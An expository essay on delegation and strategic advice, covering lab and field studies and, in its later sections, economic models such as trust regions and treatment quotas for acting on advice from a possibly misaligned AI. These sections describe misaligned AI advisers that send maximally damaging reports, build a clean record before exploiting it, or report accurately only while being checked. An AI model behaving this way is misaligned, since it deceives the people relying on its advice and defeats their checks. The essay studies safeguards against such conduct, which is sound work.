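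To profit, the principal needs some other difference between itself and the agent, such as the agent's dislike of risk. Suppose the manager's payoff is the square root of her budget. Head office can give her a guaranteed budget of 0.42 when the state is low, and a 79% chance of 0.67 and otherwise nothing when it is high. She values the two equally, but the gamble has a higher average, which suits head office in the high state. With a rule that almost always binds, head office's loss can get arbitrarily close to 0.235, about 6% less than with no advice.

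Iakovlev's two numerical examples each have three states, and the principal can guarantee itself only the payoff from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question. In one, an insurance company gets about 0.21 without communication, can guarantee itself 0.23, and could get 0.27 under full commitment if the applicant cooperated. In the other, the guarantee raises the principal's payoff only from 0.238 to 0.24.

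The probability that the rule binds also has to match the budgets the rule sets. If the budgets in the two-state example stay at 0 and 1 but the rule binds 60% of the time, no response by head office can make the messages equally good, and every manager says "high". If the rule binds 40% of the time, the manager reveals the state only partly.

Iakovlev applies the model mainly to automated decisions such as lending. An algorithm follows the rule in a share χ of cases, and a human uses discretion in the rest. Full automation is never best by his criterion, because applicants report informatively only if a human might read what they say. The human's share can be very small, as long as applicants know how large it is and the designers adjust the algorithm's responses to match.

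## What experiments with people show

The models assume that people fully work out each other's incentives and care only about the action chosen. Researchers can seldom test these assumptions with data from real organisations, because they can observe neither an adviser's bias nor the true state. In a laboratory, they set the bias, know the state and pay participants according to the model's payoffs.

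### Advisers reveal more than predicted

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested cheap talk on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants. In each round a computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the agent, who sent the principal a message about it. The principal then picked a whole number a from 1 to 9 and earned

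110 − 10 × |a − θ|^1.4

points. The agent's payoff had the same form, but her ideal action was θ + b. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium at each bias. A correlation of 1 between messages and states means the agents revealed everything, and 0 means they revealed nothing.

| Bias b | Message–state correlation, predicted | Actual | Principal's average payoff, predicted | Actual |
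|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Advice became less informative as the agents' bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at every bias above 0.5, the agents revealed more information than any equilibrium allows. Their messages were clearly informative even at a bias of 4, where the theory predicts they would carry no information.

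The principals did not benefit from the extra information. With b = 4, a principal who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. The principals in the experiment averaged 65.8, because they trusted the messages too much. When an agent reported a 5, for example, the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. The frequencies that Cai and Wang report imply that a principal who believed this message and chose 5 would have averaged about 70 points, while one who discounted it and chose 3 would have averaged about 80. The agents gained from the principals' trust, earning an average of 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

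In theory, padding and discounting have no natural stopping point, but most people in the laboratory seem to stop after a step or two. Some agents told the truth, and others reported the action they wanted. Some principals believed what they heard, and others subtracted the bias. This explains why reports of 5 came both from truthful agents in state 5 and from agents in state 1 who had added 4. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*, in which each person assumes that others think one step less far than she does. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their participants as a level-k type.

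Practice made no clear difference, at least over the 31 rounds of the longest session. It also made little difference whether the agents knew the state exactly or received only a noisy signal of it, so the principals were probably not just deferring to an expert. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. Still, these were students advising strangers for perhaps 10 to 30 dollars. A division manager who has spent years learning how head office treats her figures may well behave more as the theory predicts.

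### How much choice principals allow

The experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tests permitted sets as well as advice. It had 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam, in two waves that began in 2014. The principal and the agent had to choose one of three projects, A, B or C, and only the agent knew which of four states held. In three of the states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the conflict state, A was worth 120 points to the principal and 10 to the agent, C was worth 10 to the principal and 120 to the agent, and B was worth 80 to each.

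The experimenters varied the chance that the principal's and agent's interests would agree. At 60%, a principal who delegates can expect 60 points if he allows all three projects, 70 if he allows A and B, and 64 if he allows only A, so ruling out C is best. At 75%, it is best to allow all three, and at 40%, it is best to allow only A.

| Chance that interests agree | Best number of projects to allow | Principals allowing three | Allowing two | Allowing one | Average number allowed |
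|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 2 | 14% | 64% | 23% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 1 | 13% | 45% | 42% | 1.7 |

Principals gave agents less freedom as their interests diverged, which is the central prediction of delegation theory. But they gave too much freedom when conflict was most likely. The drop in the average from 1.9 to 1.7 is also not statistically significant by itself.

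Limits might also have backfired. In earlier experiments without private information, some workers punished the person who had restricted them because they resented being controlled. In one state of the Amsterdam game, both parties wanted C, and a principal who had ruled it out left them with at most 10 points each. The agent could retaliate by choosing A, which gave both of them nothing, but agents did this in at most 10% of cases. Agents also showed little gratitude for being given freedom. When the principal allowed all three projects and the conflict state came up, at least three quarters of agents took C and left the principal with 10 points. The standard model's selfish agent describes these people fairly well.

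Being able to set limits made principals more willing to delegate. In the second wave, when they could restrict the agent, they delegated 35% of the time at a 60% chance of agreement and 29% of the time at a 40% chance. When they had to either hand over the decision fully or keep it, they delegated only 15% and 6% of the time, respectively.

### Why principals keep the decision

Principals kept the decision and listened to advice in 63% to 71% of cases, even when they could have delegated it within limits. This choice was mostly sensible. In earlier rounds, where the experimenters imposed one arrangement or the other, keeping the decision earned principals significantly more when the chance of agreement was 60% and made no significant difference at 75% or 40%.

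Advice worked well because agents nearly always told the truth when interests agreed. They usually lied when interests conflicted, and admitted the conflict or declined to give advice in only 2% to 12% of cases. When interests had a 40% chance of agreeing, principals in the predicted equilibrium would learn nothing from advice and always choose A. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof show how this equilibrium can fail if a few principals are trusting. Suppose a share γ of principals believe whatever they hear and the rest always choose A. An agent who knows that both parties want B gets nothing if she lets the principal choose A, but averages 100γ points if she tells the truth, so she does better to be honest even if hardly anyone believes her. Once agents are honest in such cases, the other principals have a reason to listen too.

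A dislike of lying explains less. In a separate game of pure conflict, 34% of the agents told the truth whatever the state, but few of them did so in the conflict state of the main game. The wording of the advice may matter a little. At a 60% chance of agreement, agents who could only make statements about the state were honest in 16% of conflict cases, compared with 2.5% for agents who could only recommend a project.

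As in Cai and Wang's experiment, principals listened too much when the conflict was severe. When the chance of agreement was 40%, they would have earned more by always choosing A than they did with either advice or delegation.

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, compared full handover with advice in two games. In the first, the principal did worse by handing over the decision than by keeping it, even if the agent's advice was worthless. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told them the truth. In the second, handing over was better for the principal than the only equilibrium with advice, in which the agent conveys nothing. Principals delegated significantly more often than they kept the decision, which supports Dessein's case for handover, though not completely. Some principals kept the decision, and some agents gave them useful information.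 Lai and Lim conclude that these principals expected agents to be less than fully strategic, and the agents' behaviour was consistent with that expectation.

Principals sometimes keep authority for reasons other than the good advice they receive. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, ran a laboratory version of Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the parties have to work to find out which projects are good. Principals often kept authority even though they would have earned more by giving it up. The party in control also worked harder than was worthwhile, while many subordinates would have earned more by working harder.

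The subordinates' behaviour means that head office loses more by keeping control than the model implies. If real managers give up research at a lower risk of being overruled than the model predicts, head office loses their research in cases where it expected to keep it.

Fehr and colleagues take their results to mean that people value authority apart from what it earns them. Regret could produce much the same pattern. A person in control may work too hard because she would regret losing the choice through lack of effort, and a subordinate may work too little because she would regret doing good research that was then overruled.

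The Amsterdam experiment offers less support for a taste for power. Principals' answers to questions about control, power and authority did not predict whether they delegated. Those who had earned more from delegation than from advice in earlier rounds were more likely to delegate later, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.60. A liking for authority may matter more when both parties compete to have their own research count, as they do in Aghion and Tirole's model.

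### Discretion in real organisations

In laboratory experiments, the principal deals with one agent at a time, but in a government, the official who checks an agent's decisions is often also an agent with his own interests. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. They gave some officers more authority to buy goods without a monitor's approval and offered some a financial incentive.

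Bandiera and colleagues found that giving procurement officers more autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The gain was larger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect except where monitors did not delay approvals. Records of how officers spent their time showed that those with more autonomy spent more of it on procurement, but this lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

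In the model that Bandiera and colleagues use, the best arrangement depends on whether the officers or their monitors are closer to the government's aims, so the usual comparison between an unbiased principal and a biased agent does not fit this case. The experiment shows that many monitors were the larger problem, but not that the officers were unbiased or that autonomy would work as well for purchases whose quality is hard to judge. *Autonomy*, a VoxDev column about the study, recommends giving officers more freedom before the purchase and auditing them rigorously afterwards. Those audits would still discourage officers from abusing their freedom, without letting monitors hold up the purchase.

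In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied a regulator's freedom to decide which factories to inspect. With the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, they doubled the inspection rate for half of a sample of 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance with the pollution rules improved only slightly. The regulator concentrated its own visits on the plants it expected to pollute most, and those visits found more extreme violators than the random ones did.

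Inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experimental data, because the experiment added inspections and removed the regulator's discretion over them at the same time. The regulator's knowledge was poor, and it could have done better with good monitoring equipment. Still, an agent with rough local knowledge can be worth trusting when the alternative is a rule that uses none of it.

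Hiring managers who used their discretion more got worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. New hires stayed about 15% longer after a firm adopted the test. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

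If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it didn't measure, more exceptions should have been associated with better hires. That wasn't the pattern, so many managers were apparently biased or mistaken. However, the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it measures success mainly by how long workers stayed. A manager may have had good reasons to hire someone likely to leave early, such as unusual productivity.

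The two studies differ in what the principal could use instead of the agent's judgement. The earlier rule for full handover compared the agent's squared bias with the variance of the state. A firm with test scores should apply that rule using only the variance that remains after it has seen them. A good test reduces that variance, so it weakens the case for discretion even if the manager is no more biased. In Gujarat, the alternative to the regulator's judgement was a lottery, which contains no information.

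### When the adviser is a program

Principals may respond differently to an automated adviser than to a person. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested this online with 262 students at Waseda University in Japan. A hidden pot was either blue or red, and three of its five balls matched its colour. In each round the adviser saw three draws and recommended a colour, and a guesser then chose a colour. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so the adviser's evidence built up.

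The guesser knew the chance that her adviser was unbiased, which was 50%, 80% or 100% depending on the group. A biased adviser earned money whenever the guesser picked one particular colour, whether or not that colour was correct.

A guesser with no evidence of her own should follow every recommendation, because an unbiased adviser's recommendations are right more often than not and a biased adviser's are uninformative. In the first round, the majority colour among three draws is correct 65% of the time, so an adviser with a 50% chance of being unbiased is right about 57% of the time, which is still better than guessing.

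Guessers whose human advisers might be biased followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it when the adviser changed her recommendation or kept repeating it. Kamijo and colleagues interpret this as a dilemma for experts, who can seem ignorant if they revise their advice and biased if they repeat it. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, a changed recommendation still made them less likely to comply, but a repeated one did not.

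Some guessers could also draw one ball per round themselves. They followed recommendations about as often as guessers who could not, and guessed no less accurately, though in theory drawing might have made them worse off by undermining honest advice. Their own draws helped them reject wrong advice.

In other groups a computer program gave the advice. The unbiased program recommended the colour that was more likely given all its draws, and the biased one always recommended its own colour, each with a 10% chance of error. Compliance was about 6 percentage points higher with the programs than with people (standard error 3.5), so the overall difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for biased advisers, at 15 points (standard error 6.7). A guesser gains nothing from following biased advisers, because their recommendations contain no information about the pot.

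Kamijo and colleagues conclude that automated advice can ease the experts' dilemma, but their estimates support this better for repetition than for reversals. When the adviser might be biased, each further repetition reduced compliance about a quarter as much with a program as with a person, while a reversal reduced it almost as much with a program as with a person. The only group in which neither had a significant effect was the one advised by a program known to be unbiased, and that group had just 18 guessers.

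Guessers may have trusted the programs more because they knew the programs' rule and received steadier advice. The experimenters told them exactly how the programs chose recommendations, including the error rate, but no one could tell them how a human adviser would behave. The programs also gave better advice. Unbiased human advisers mostly followed the latest three draws and neglected earlier ones, so they changed their minds more often than the evidence warranted. Games also lasted 20 rounds with a possibly biased program, twice as long as with a possibly biased person. Guessers might not have trusted a program more than a person if they had not known its rule.

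## Acting on advice from an AI that may be misaligned

The guessers in the Waseda experiment knew exactly how their program chose its recommendations, but a company that asks an AI system for advice usually doesn't have that knowledge. Suppose head office gives an AI the division's order book and asks what the budget should be. Most of the methods described so far rely on knowing the direction of the adviser's bias, and many also use its size. Head office may know neither. The AI may be reliable, it may push budgets up or down, or it may go wrong in a way nobody has thought of. A cap of 0.9 would not stop head office from following a recommendation of 0.1 when the division needs 0.8.

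### Doubts about motives

In the mildest version of this problem, head office knows which way a biased adviser would lean, but not whether its own adviser is biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who sees a hint about whether the state is 0 or 1 and then reports to a decision maker. The two states are equally likely, and the decision maker's best action equals the probability of state 1. A good adviser shares the decision maker's aims, while a bad one always wants the highest possible action.

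Suppose the hint is right 90% of the time and the adviser is good with probability 0.8. In their last interaction, a good adviser reports truthfully and a bad one always says 1. A report of 0 can then come only from a good adviser, so the decision maker accepts it in full and chooses 0.1. A report of 1 might come from either, so he discounts it and chooses 0.77 instead of 0.9. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, find a similar asymmetry when investors are unsure of an analyst's incentives. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match theirs can credibly convey bad news about a stock but never good news.

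If the direction of the bias is also unknown, both messages are suspect. Checking the adviser's facts may not be enough either. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) shows that when the direction of bias is uncertain, some experts who disclose verifiable information can still get exactly the decision they want.

Head office does not always benefit from knowing the adviser's bias. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many cases both parties do better if the bias stays hidden, because a strongly biased expert can then communicate more precisely. But their expert still has a definite bias, and the decision maker can work out how it would affect the expert's reports. Head office has much less basis for working out how an AI's advice would be affected if the AI may fail in unforeseen ways.

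### A guarantee against the worst case

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, propose a rule for this situation. The adviser has evidence about the state, which the model summarises as a belief: the probability that it gives to each possible state. With probability α the adviser is aligned and reports this belief truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The decision maker knows α but assumes nothing about how a misaligned adviser behaves. She picks the rule that maximises

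α × (expected payoff if the reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (expected payoff under the most damaging reports).

She may also have her own information, which she combines with the report in the usual way. Dworczak and Smolin show that she never gains by distorting it.

Their main result is that the best rule always has the same form. The decision maker chooses a *trust region*, a set of beliefs that she will accept if the adviser reports them. If the adviser reports a belief outside the region, she acts as though the report had been the nearest belief inside it.

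"Nearest" here means the trusted belief that would cost her least to act on if the report were true. In symbols, let U(m) be her best expected payoff when she holds belief m. With two states, acting on m′ when the truth is m costs her

U(m) − U(m′) − U′(m′)(m − m′),

which mathematicians call a Bregman distance. With squared losses it is simply (m − m′)².

The argument for this result resembles the earlier one for replacing rules for using advice with permitted sets. A misaligned adviser can send any report, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses the decision maker is ever willing to give. Once she has chosen that set of responses, she can match them to reports in the way that works best with an aligned adviser. She gives the exact response to a report if it is in the set, and otherwise the response in the set that would be best if the report were true.

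She then has to decide how large to make the region. A larger region makes better use of an aligned adviser but lets a misaligned one do more harm. Filling in the middle of the region adds no risk, because a misaligned adviser does the most damage at the edges and would never use the new options. Dworczak and Smolin show that the region can always be a single connected piece, though with more than two states it may have a complicated shape.

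### A worked example with two states

Suppose demand next year will be either low or high, and the right budget is 0 if it is low and 1 if it is high. The AI studies the order book and estimates the probability μ that demand will be high. Before the AI reports, head office thinks μ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Head office's loss is the squared difference between the actual budget and the right one, so if it knew μ, its best budget would be μ. The figures below are calculated from Dworczak and Smolin's equations for the two-state case.

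By symmetry, the trust region runs from some p up to 1 − p. A misaligned AI does the most harm by pushing the budget to the end of the region farther from the truth, so it reports a low value if μ is above 1/2 and a high value if μ is below 1/2.

Now consider what head office should think when it hears a report of p or less. An aligned AI sends such reports with probability p, and its estimates then average p/2. A misaligned AI sends them with probability 1/2, and its estimates then average 3/4. Head office's best guess of μ should be exactly p:

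[α × p × p/2 + (1 − α) × 1/2 × 3/4] / [α × p + (1 − α) × 1/2] = p.

This simplifies to

4αp² + 4(1 − α)p − 3(1 − α) = 0,

and the solution is

p = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α.

At α = 1/2 this gives p = 1/2, so the region shrinks to just head office's initial belief. Head office then ignores the AI, as it does for any lower α.

The table shows head office's loss if a misaligned AI does as much harm as it can. The loss is the average squared distance between the budget and μ, which leaves out the loss from uncertainty about demand that would remain even with a truthful AI. Ignoring the AI gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, as in the earlier example.

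| Alignment probability α | Trust region | Share of an aligned AI's estimates outside it | Loss with the trust region | Loss if head office believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 only | 100% | 0.083 | 0.292 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% | 0.081 | 0.233 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 65% | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 48% | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 16% | 0.0050 | 0.0058 |

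Believing everything the AI says is better than never asking it only when α is above 6/7, or about 86%, so at α = 0.8 it is worse. The trust region is better than never asking at any α above 1/2, but the improvement is small when α is just above 1/2. If the AI has a 60% chance of being aligned, the trust region reduces the loss by only 3%.

The region also widens slowly. When α is close to 1, p is roughly proportional to the square root of the chance of misalignment, so head office must cut that chance to a quarter to halve the share of honest estimates it refuses to take at face value.

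A small chance of the worst case can cause a larger loss than a modest bias that is certain. Letting a manager with b = 0.1 set the budget freely gave a loss of 0.01. α has to be about 98% to guarantee a loss that low with the AI.

### Why extreme reports are the dangerous ones

Suppose α = 0.9 and the AI reports 1. If the report is truthful, treating it as 0.76 gives head office a loss of 0.24², or about 0.06. If the AI is misaligned and its real estimate is 0.1, believing the report would give a loss of 0.9², or 0.81, while treating it as 0.76 reduces the loss to about 0.44. Head office gives up a little accuracy in the likely case to reduce a much larger loss in the unlikely one.

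Some clipping is worthwhile at any α below 1. Lowering the upper limit from 1 to 0.99 affects only 1% of an aligned AI's estimates and adds at most 0.0001 to the loss on each. But it reduces the loss from every high report by a misaligned AI, by about 0.015 on average. As the limit falls further, the loss from misreading honest estimates grows until it balances the gain.

In the cheap-talk model with a known upward bias, advice becomes steadily vaguer as the recommended budget rises. Here, by contrast, head office learns the exact estimate if it is moderate, and learns only that it was high or low if it falls outside the limits.

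If head office has no information of its own, the trust region is also a permitted set, because letting the AI set any budget between 0.24 and 0.76 would give the same results. Head office needed only a ceiling for the manager, but it needs a floor as well for the AI. If it knew that a misaligned AI would always push for the largest budget, then at α = 0.9 it would keep the upper limit of 0.76 but believe every low report. The loss would be 0.019 instead of 0.036, so not knowing which way a misaligned AI would push nearly doubles the loss.

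Dworczak and Smolin apply their model to a doctor who must decide whether to order more tests after interviewing a patient and seeing an AI's reading of an X-ray. If needless tests and missed illness are equally bad, and her own belief and the AI's are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the trust region is the same as in the budget example. Suppose α = 0.9 and the AI puts the chance of illness at 99%. A doctor who fully trusted this report would order tests unless her own evidence put the chance below 1%. Under the trust-region rule, she treats the report as 76% and orders tests only if her own evidence puts the chance at 24% or more. Her decision under this rule always depends partly on her own evidence, however confident the AI's report is.

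If missing an illness is worse than ordering needless tests, the region moves up, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low ones less, because small changes in belief then affect her decision less when illness is likely. But the shift is small. At α = 0.9, the region moves from 0.238–0.762 to 0.244–0.769 if missing an illness is three times as bad.

### How much alignment makes advice worth having

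In the two-state example, head office benefits from the AI only if α is above 1/2. Dworczak and Smolin call this threshold the *minimal viable alignment*. They prove that it is never above 1/2 if every piece of information is at least somewhat useful to the decision maker. With N states, it can be as low as 1/N.

Advice can be worth following even when the adviser is probably misaligned. Suppose one of ten machines has a hidden fault and head office has time to inspect only one. With probability α, the AI is aligned, knows which machine is faulty and names it. If head office picks a machine at random, it finds the fault 10% of the time. If it inspects the machine the AI names, it finds the fault with probability at least α, even if a misaligned AI always names a sound machine. At α = 0.2, following the advice at least doubles the chance of finding the fault. With only two machines, a random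 choice is right half the time, so α must be above 1/2 to guarantee that following the advice is better.

A misaligned AI can make advice worthless only by giving enough false reports to offset the true ones. With ten machines, the report "machine 4" gives no information about where the fault is only if the AI names machine 4 as often when the fault is in each of the other nine as when it is in machine 4. That takes nine false reports for every true one, so 1 − α must be at least 9α. With two machines, one false report for every true one is enough.

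However, a large number of states doesn't guarantee a low threshold. Dworczak and Smolin give an example in which the adviser's possible beliefs fill a ball, spread evenly in every direction from the centre, and the decision maker's payoff depends only on how far her belief is from the centre. The threshold is then 1/2 however many states there are, because a misaligned adviser can cancel any belief by reporting its exact opposite. The best trust region is a smaller ball. If the distance of the adviser's belief from the centre is uniformly distributed, the smaller ball's radius at α = 0.9 is 52% of the full ball's, the same proportion as in the budget example. A low threshold is therefore more plausible for questions like "which of these is faulty?" than for questions like "how much?", where overstatements and understatements can offset each other.

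### Decisions with only two options

Many decisions are yes or no. Suppose head office must either approve or reject a new production line, and has no information of its own. Let G be the average gain from approving the line, taken over all cases, with the gain counted as zero when the AI's evidence is against approval. Let L be the average loss from approving it, also taken over all cases, with the loss counted as zero when the evidence favours approval.

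If head office follows the advice, an aligned AI earns it G. A misaligned AI gets every bad line approved and every good one rejected, which costs it L. Its guarantee is therefore αG − (1 − α)L. Without advice it can reject every line, for a payoff of zero, or approve every line, for a payoff of G − L. Following the advice beats both if

α > max(L, G) / (L + G).

Head office should ignore the AI below this threshold and follow every recommendation above it, including the extreme ones. Dworczak and Smolin show that a partial trust region is never strictly better, because head office has no intermediate action that would limit the damage. Demanding a more confident report before approving the line wouldn't help either, because a misaligned AI would send one and head office would lose some honest recommendations.

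The threshold is lowest, at 1/2, when G and L are equal. It is much higher when one option is usually right. Suppose a line costs 0.8 and earns 1 if demand is high, and the AI's estimate of that chance is again uniform. The line is worth building only when the estimate is above 0.8. Then G is 0.02, L is 0.32, and the threshold is 94%. An AI with a 90% chance of being aligned would be useless for this decision, although it reduces the guaranteed loss by more than half when head office can choose any budget. (The general limit of 1/2 doesn't apply here because small changes in the estimate usually make no difference to a yes-or-no decision.)

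Head office should therefore look for intermediate options, such as building a small pilot line or ordering a second appraisal, before it consults the AI.

### Why the rule needs no commitment

Unlike a cap, the trust region gives head office no reason to break its own rule, provided that head office expects the worst from a misaligned AI.

In the example with α = 0.9, head office knows that a misaligned AI would never report 0.5, because it can do more damage with an extreme report. A report of 0.5 must therefore be truthful, and head office acts on it. Of the reports at or above 0.76, about 81% come from an aligned AI, whose estimates average 0.88. The other 19% come from a misaligned AI, whose estimates average 0.25. The overall average is 0.76, so under the rule head office acts on 0.76 when it receives any of these reports.

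For this to hold after each report separately, a misaligned AI must send more extreme reports more often. For example, it could report 1 often enough that 32% of those reports are false. Head office's best guess after hearing 1 is then 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.25, which is again 0.76. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such reporting strategies exist whenever the sets of possible beliefs and private signals are finite, and they construct one for the two-state case. The rule therefore differs from the earlier partial commitments, which worked only if head office was bound at least some of the time.

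But this depends on what head office believes about misaligned AIs. Suppose it thinks a misaligned AI would always report exactly 0.76, which would do as much harm as a higher report because head office treats everything above 0.76 alike. A report of 1 would then have to be truthful, and head office would want to act on it in full. If it did, a misaligned AI could start reporting 1. An official who has seen a hundred extreme reports turn out to be right may also conclude that such reports can be trusted in full. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that organisations fix the rule in advance instead of judging each report as it comes, which suggests that some commitment is useful in practice even if it has no value in the model.

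### Where α would come from

The model takes α as given, but moderate mistakes about it don't do much damage. If head office uses the region for α = 0.9 when the true value is 0.8, its guaranteed loss is 0.064 instead of 0.059. With that region, it still does better than it would without advice as long as the true value is at least 0.73.

Arriving at any figure is harder, because the AI's record can mislead. A misaligned adviser may have reason to give good advice for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may gain by exploiting that reputation. A clean record on small decisions is therefore weak evidence that the AI's advice on a large one will be good.

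Head office could also compare several advisers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a method for training AI systems on the judgements of several experts, some of them hostile. The method learns how far to trust each expert, and reverses the judgements of those who are consistently wrong. It works well when most experts are reliable, but when hostile experts outnumber reliable ones, it can trust the hostile experts and reverse the judgements of the reliable ones. So agreement among advisers is good evidence only if head office already has reason to think that most of them are reliable. Asking several copies of the same AI would hardly help, since they are likely to share faults.

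For the same reason, if a company uses one AI with α = 0.9 for a thousand budgets, it faces a 10% chance that all thousand reports are unreliable, rather than one unreliable report in every ten. The average loss per budget is the same in both cases, but the company may care a great deal about the difference.

Dworczak and Smolin also assume that an aligned adviser tells the truth. They note that the results would be equivalent if the adviser instead wanted to maximise the decision maker's payoff, but their model has only one decision. In Morris's model the adviser will give advice again, and a good adviser who reports 1 looks more like a bad one, even if the report proves correct. If she cares enough about being heard in future, her advice conveys nothing. An AI that developers trained or selected for appearing trustworthy might likewise avoid true reports that resemble those of a misaligned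 system.

### What the aligned AI knows

Head office also needs to know how well informed an aligned AI would be. In the budget example, its estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If an aligned AI instead always knew whether demand would be high, it would truthfully report only 0 or 1, so extreme reports would be much less suspicious. At α = 0.9, head office should then treat a report of 1 as 0.9 and a report of 0 as 0.1. If it used these wider limits when the estimates were spread evenly, its guaranteed loss would be 0.045 instead of 0.036.

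The rule also assumes that an aligned AI's probabilities are accurate. If demand is high in only half of the cases where the AI gives a 70% chance, head office will overspend even though the AI is aligned. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a weaker condition than full accuracy is enough. If, for each action, the forecasts are right on average across all the cases in which they would make that action look best, a decision maker who wants the best worst-case result should take them at face value. Head office can check past data for this kind of accuracy, but passing the check doesn't show that the AI is aligned, because a misaligned AI could report accurately only while head office is checking.

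The AI's knowledge depends partly on what head office shows it. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the decision maker would never share her own information with the adviser, but other models, including the one in *Friend or Foe* (2025), treat the AI's inputs as the main thing to control.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Dworczak and Smolin assume that a misaligned AI always does as much harm as possible, though they don't claim that misaligned systems are out to hurt their users. They argue that misalignment can take many forms, with different implications for the AI's reports, so a decision maker who cannot rule out any particular report should choose a rule that holds up against all of them. They add that the assumption is sometimes literally true, as when an enemy intercepts and alters messages between allies.

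*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner who observes an expert and assumes that the expert always acts optimally. If the expert occasionally makes mistakes, the learner still learns the truth, but more slowly. Misaligned or hostile experts can cause more serious failures.

In the budget example, suppose α = 0.9 and a misaligned AI reports random numbers unrelated to its evidence. Head office's loss is then 0.017 if it believes every report and 0.021 if it uses the trust region. If a misaligned AI instead chooses the most harmful reports it can, the losses are 0.058 and 0.036. The trust region therefore raises the loss by 0.004 in the first case and lowers it by 0.022 in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, the trust region is the better rule as long as at least one misaligned AI in six would choose the most harmful reports.

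## Choosing which cases an AI decides and what it may see

A trust region limits how far a single report can move a decision. A principal can also limit which decisions the AI makes and what information it has when making them. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang work out how to do both when the AI may be misaligned.

The main example is a hospital that must decide which patients should have a risky treatment. Treating a patient who would benefit is worth 1, treating one who wouldn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital sorts patients into groups, for instance by age, and knows the share p of each group that would benefit. It doesn't know which patients those are, but an AI that sees the patients' scans, notes and genetic data might.

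An aligned AI picks patients to make the hospital's payoff as high as possible, and a misaligned one picks them to make it as low as possible. The hospital maximises

α × (best-case payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst-case payoff).

The September 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* notes that the weight on the worst case can represent the probability of misalignment, so α is again the probability of alignment. In both cases the inputs are as informative as the hospital thinks possible, because a misaligned AI also needs good information to find the patients who would not benefit.

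### Fixing how many patients the AI treats

The hospital's first safeguard is a quota, like the quotas for human agents described earlier. It fixes the share of each group that will be treated, and the AI chooses the patients.

Suppose 30% of a group benefit from treatment, and the hospital puts no limits on the AI's inputs. With a quota of 30%, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of +0.3 per patient in the group. A misaligned AI fills the quota with patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −0.3. With a quota of 10%, the payoffs are +0.1 and −0.1. Raising the quota from 0 to 30% therefore improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount. Quotas above 30% are worse than a quota of 30% in both cases. At 40%, for example, even an aligned AI has to treat some patients who don't benefit, so the payoffs are +0.2 and −0.4.

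A quota of r, up to 30%, is worth αr − (1 − α)r, or (2α − 1)r. The hospital should use the full 30% if α is above 1/2, and otherwise treat nobody. The same threshold applies to every group. If 70% of a group benefit, the hospital without the AI would treat everyone and get 0.4. A quota of 70% changes this to 0.7 at best and 0.1 at worst, again a gain or loss of 0.3.

The quota only prevents a much worse trade-off between gains and losses. Without it, a misaligned AI could treat every patient in the first group who doesn't benefit (70% of the group), for a payoff of −0.7. The hospital would then need α above 70% instead of 50%.

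The September 2025 version had no quotas. The hospital asked the AI how a patient attribute related to the chance of benefiting, and then treated everyone whose reported chance was at least one half. The AI's report had to agree with the group's known success rate. To limit the risk, the hospital chose an attribute that singled out only a few patients. If 30% of a group benefit and the attribute singles out 10% of patients, a misaligned AI can get only those 10% treated. It cannot claim that half of the other 90% benefit, since that would be 45% of the group, more than the known 30%.

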